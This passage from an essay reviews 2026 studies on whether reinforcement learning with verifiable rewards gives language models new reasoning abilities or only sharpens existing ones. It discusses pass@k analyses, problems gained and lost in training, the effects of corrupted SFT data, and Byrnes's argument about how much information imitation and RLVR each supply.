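In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this mechanism directly. They invented four symbolic systems with their own rules and used GRPO to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 12,800 problems that each needed a single operation. They then tested the models on problems that needed two to five operations. Success rates on these problems correlated with the product of the success rates for the separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

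The team regards the result as a new capability. In their illustration, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. Raising the success rate on each step to 70% raises the overall rate to 16.8%. They treat a problem as beyond a model if the model fails to solve it 128 times in a row. But a model with a 0.24% success rate has about a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, and about a 92% chance in 1,024. So by Yue and colleagues' standard, this model could already solve the problem before training.

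In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the models never had to find a five-step solution through exploration during training, because practice on single steps was enough to make longer solutions common.

### Gains that an average hides

A model's pass@256 can fall after training even if it solves some new problems, because it may lose the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen and colleagues therefore tracked individual problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 competition problems and tested it on 976 others, with 256 attempts at each.

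| Base model's result | Problems | Change by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 265 | 38 solved at least once |
| Solved at least once | 711 | 152 never solved |

The model had solved 70 of the 265 after only two passes, so it later lost access to many of its early gains.

Some of these gains will be luck. A problem that the model solves once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of going unsolved in one batch of 256 attempts and a 40% chance of being solved in the next. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a problem has one correct answer across both batches, it would fall in the later batch by chance half the time. If there are five, they would all fall there by chance 3% of the time. Of the 38 problems gained, 17 had at least two correct answers, but only 3 had at least five. The losses are less likely to be luck, because the base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems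 at least five times each. Running the unchanged base model for a second batch of 256 attempts would show how many problems are newly solved without any training.

The team blames the losses on continued training on problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so further training can't add that problem to the set it can solve. But the training can still make the model favour one kind of solution and drop others needed for other problems.

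To test this, they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from these problems, but this version gave every wrong answer a reward of −1, which made the answers the model had just tried less likely. XPO's exploration term works in a similar way. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Many of the training problems were probably not very hard, however, because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will still fail all eight attempts 66% of the time.

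Chen and colleagues' full method concentrates training on problems with few successes. It matched or beat the base model at 256 attempts on all four of their benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, it raised single-attempt accuracy from 28.5% to 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO, and its pass@256 stayed at the base model's 78.5%. The largest gain in pass@256 was 10 points on AIME 2025, or 3 of its 30 problems. Each figure comes from one training run.

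So the method mostly preserved what the base model could do. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that another method's advantage also came mainly from not losing problems the base model could solve. It recommends reporting these losses separately, because higher single-attempt accuracy can hide them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) goes further, claiming that a planned sequence of training problems can take a model past the base model's limit. It agrees with Yue and colleagues that standard RLVR usually doesn't, since problems with no correct samples give the model no successful reasoning to reinforce.

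### The reward and the starting model

Researchers can study what the reward contributes by holding it fixed and changing the model that training starts from. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) did this in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, using OLMo-2-1B and the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. They put realistic mistakes in some or all of the worked solutions used for SFT, then ran the same GRPO training on every version of the model. They measured accuracy as the share of problems for which at least one of two attempts was correct.

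| SFT examples | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| Solutions that all contained errors | 13.8% | about 60% |
| Eight three-line examples with wrong sums | not given here | 69.3% |
| None | no SFT | 35.0% |

The reward almost completely undid the damage from bad examples. But a few examples of how to lay out an answer, with no correct arithmetic in them, nearly doubled final accuracy compared with no SFT. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT supplies the form of an answer while reinforcement learning "independently discovers functional reasoning".

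The experiment doesn't fully support the second part. OLMo-2 had learned some arithmetic in pretraining, and brief training on bad examples may have changed what it usually wrote without erasing that knowledge. In that case, GRPO could have recovered an ability the model already had. The experiment also used only one small model and easy problems.

Some of the gain from RLVR comes from better presentation, much as it does in preference training. Chen and colleagues' checker looks for an answer inside a box. When they accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. They attribute the gains from short RLVR runs partly to better instruction following.

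Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, seems to add new solutions. Yue and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning did much better than the original at every number of attempts. In their experiments, a better starting model raised the limit on which problems could be solved, and RLVR made the model more reliable at solving problems within that limit.

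### Few bits, or the right ones?

In July 2026, Byrnes argued that language models still get far more of their abilities from imitation (pretraining and SFT) than from RLVR. One reason he gives is that a model learns something from every token of text in pretraining, while in RLVR a response of many thousands of tokens may receive only a single right-or-wrong grade. Drawing on other writers' calculations, he estimates that if RLVR used half of all training compute, it might supply 0.01% of the information. RLVR's actual share of compute is uncertain; he cites one guess of 20% and says it could be more than half.

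He also points out that models' written reasoning still looks like human language. The reward usually depends only on the answer, so if RLVR had transformed how models think, he would expect their reasoning to have drifted much further from ordinary text. Developers also still pay for expert examples for models to imitate. He cites Yue and colleagues, but warns that their models are now old and were never the most advanced.

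In another made-up example, imitation raises the chance of completing a task from 1 in 10^100 to 1 in 1,000, and RLVR then raises it to 90%. Imitation contributes 322 bits of improvement, measured as a base-2 logarithm, and RLVR contributes about 10. Byrnes accepts that those 10 bits make the difference between a model that almost always fails and one that people can use.

Commenters on Byrnes's essay argued that some bits matter much more than others. Learning which pastry a bakery is known for takes information but does little for a model's reasoning. One commenter supposed that only one in 1,000 of the bits from pretraining goes towards abilities that developers want. If all the bits from RLVR did, its share would rise from Byrnes's 0.01% of all information to about 9% of the useful information. In response, Byrnes reworded a heading that had compared the two methods' contributions to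 capabilities so that it compares only their information content.

If nearly all the information in a model comes from text, RLVR probably works, in most cases, by choosing and combining things the model learned there. Counting bits can't show whether RLVR finds new strategies, though, because about 20 bits are enough to pick out a one-in-a-million method.

Byrnes mostly leaves preference training out of the comparison. He repeats the conventional view that RLHF makes models nicer and slightly less capable as a side effect. He considers DPO closer to imitation than to reinforcement learning.

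### New theorems

By 2026, AI systems were producing mathematical results that people had not. Byrnes mentions results on the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the Jacobian conjecture, about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. He understands that the developers did not release the model's reasoning for the Jacobian result, so mathematicians are unsure how the model found it.

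Mathematicians can check whether such a result is correct, but that doesn't show whether it came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a very large number of attempts. If a model had a 1-in-10,000 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, 50,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of producing at least one proof, and a proof checker could identify it. To repeat Yue and colleagues' test here, researchers would have to sample the base model many times on the same problem.

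These results therefore bear on only one meaning of "new". If they hold up, they show that a system built on human text can reach results that were not in that text, but not whether the base model would have reached them with enough samples.

Byrnes and his commenters also disagree about how new such mathematics is. One commenter argued that discoveries usually rearrange familiar ideas around a small insight, so a proof in ordinary mathematical language can still be original. Byrnes agrees that this is true of small steps, but he points out that mathematicians can follow the AI results he has in mind, mainly one on the unit distance conjecture, using concepts they already know or can learn from existing textbooks. He contrasts these results with AlphaZero, which went beyond centuries of human ideas about chess and Go in a 72-hour training run.

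### What carries over to preference training

The RLVR experiments are most informative about sampling. Preference training also draws its responses from the current policy, so it has the same difficulty with strategies that the policy almost never tries, and better judges alone would not remove it. Preference training probably also has losses similar to those at large k, since it can keep reinforcing answers that the model already gives. In one line of Olmo 3 models, the DPO stage substantially reduced variety.

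Preference training could still take models further than reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a competent judge can reward progress in a failed proof, which a right-or-wrong checker can't do. Preference training also covers writing and advice, where nobody can calculate pass@k without first deciding which answers count as good.

Researchers could compare the two kinds of reward directly in mathematics by training two copies of one SFT model on the same problems, one with an answer checker and the other with a reward model learned from mathematicians' comparisons of attempted solutions. They could then have both copies and the original model each make 1,000 or more attempts at new problems, and mark all the answers with the checker. If the copy trained on human comparisons repeatedly solved problems that the other two models never did, it would have learned something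 from the mathematicians' judgments that the other copy had not learned from right-or-wrong verdicts.
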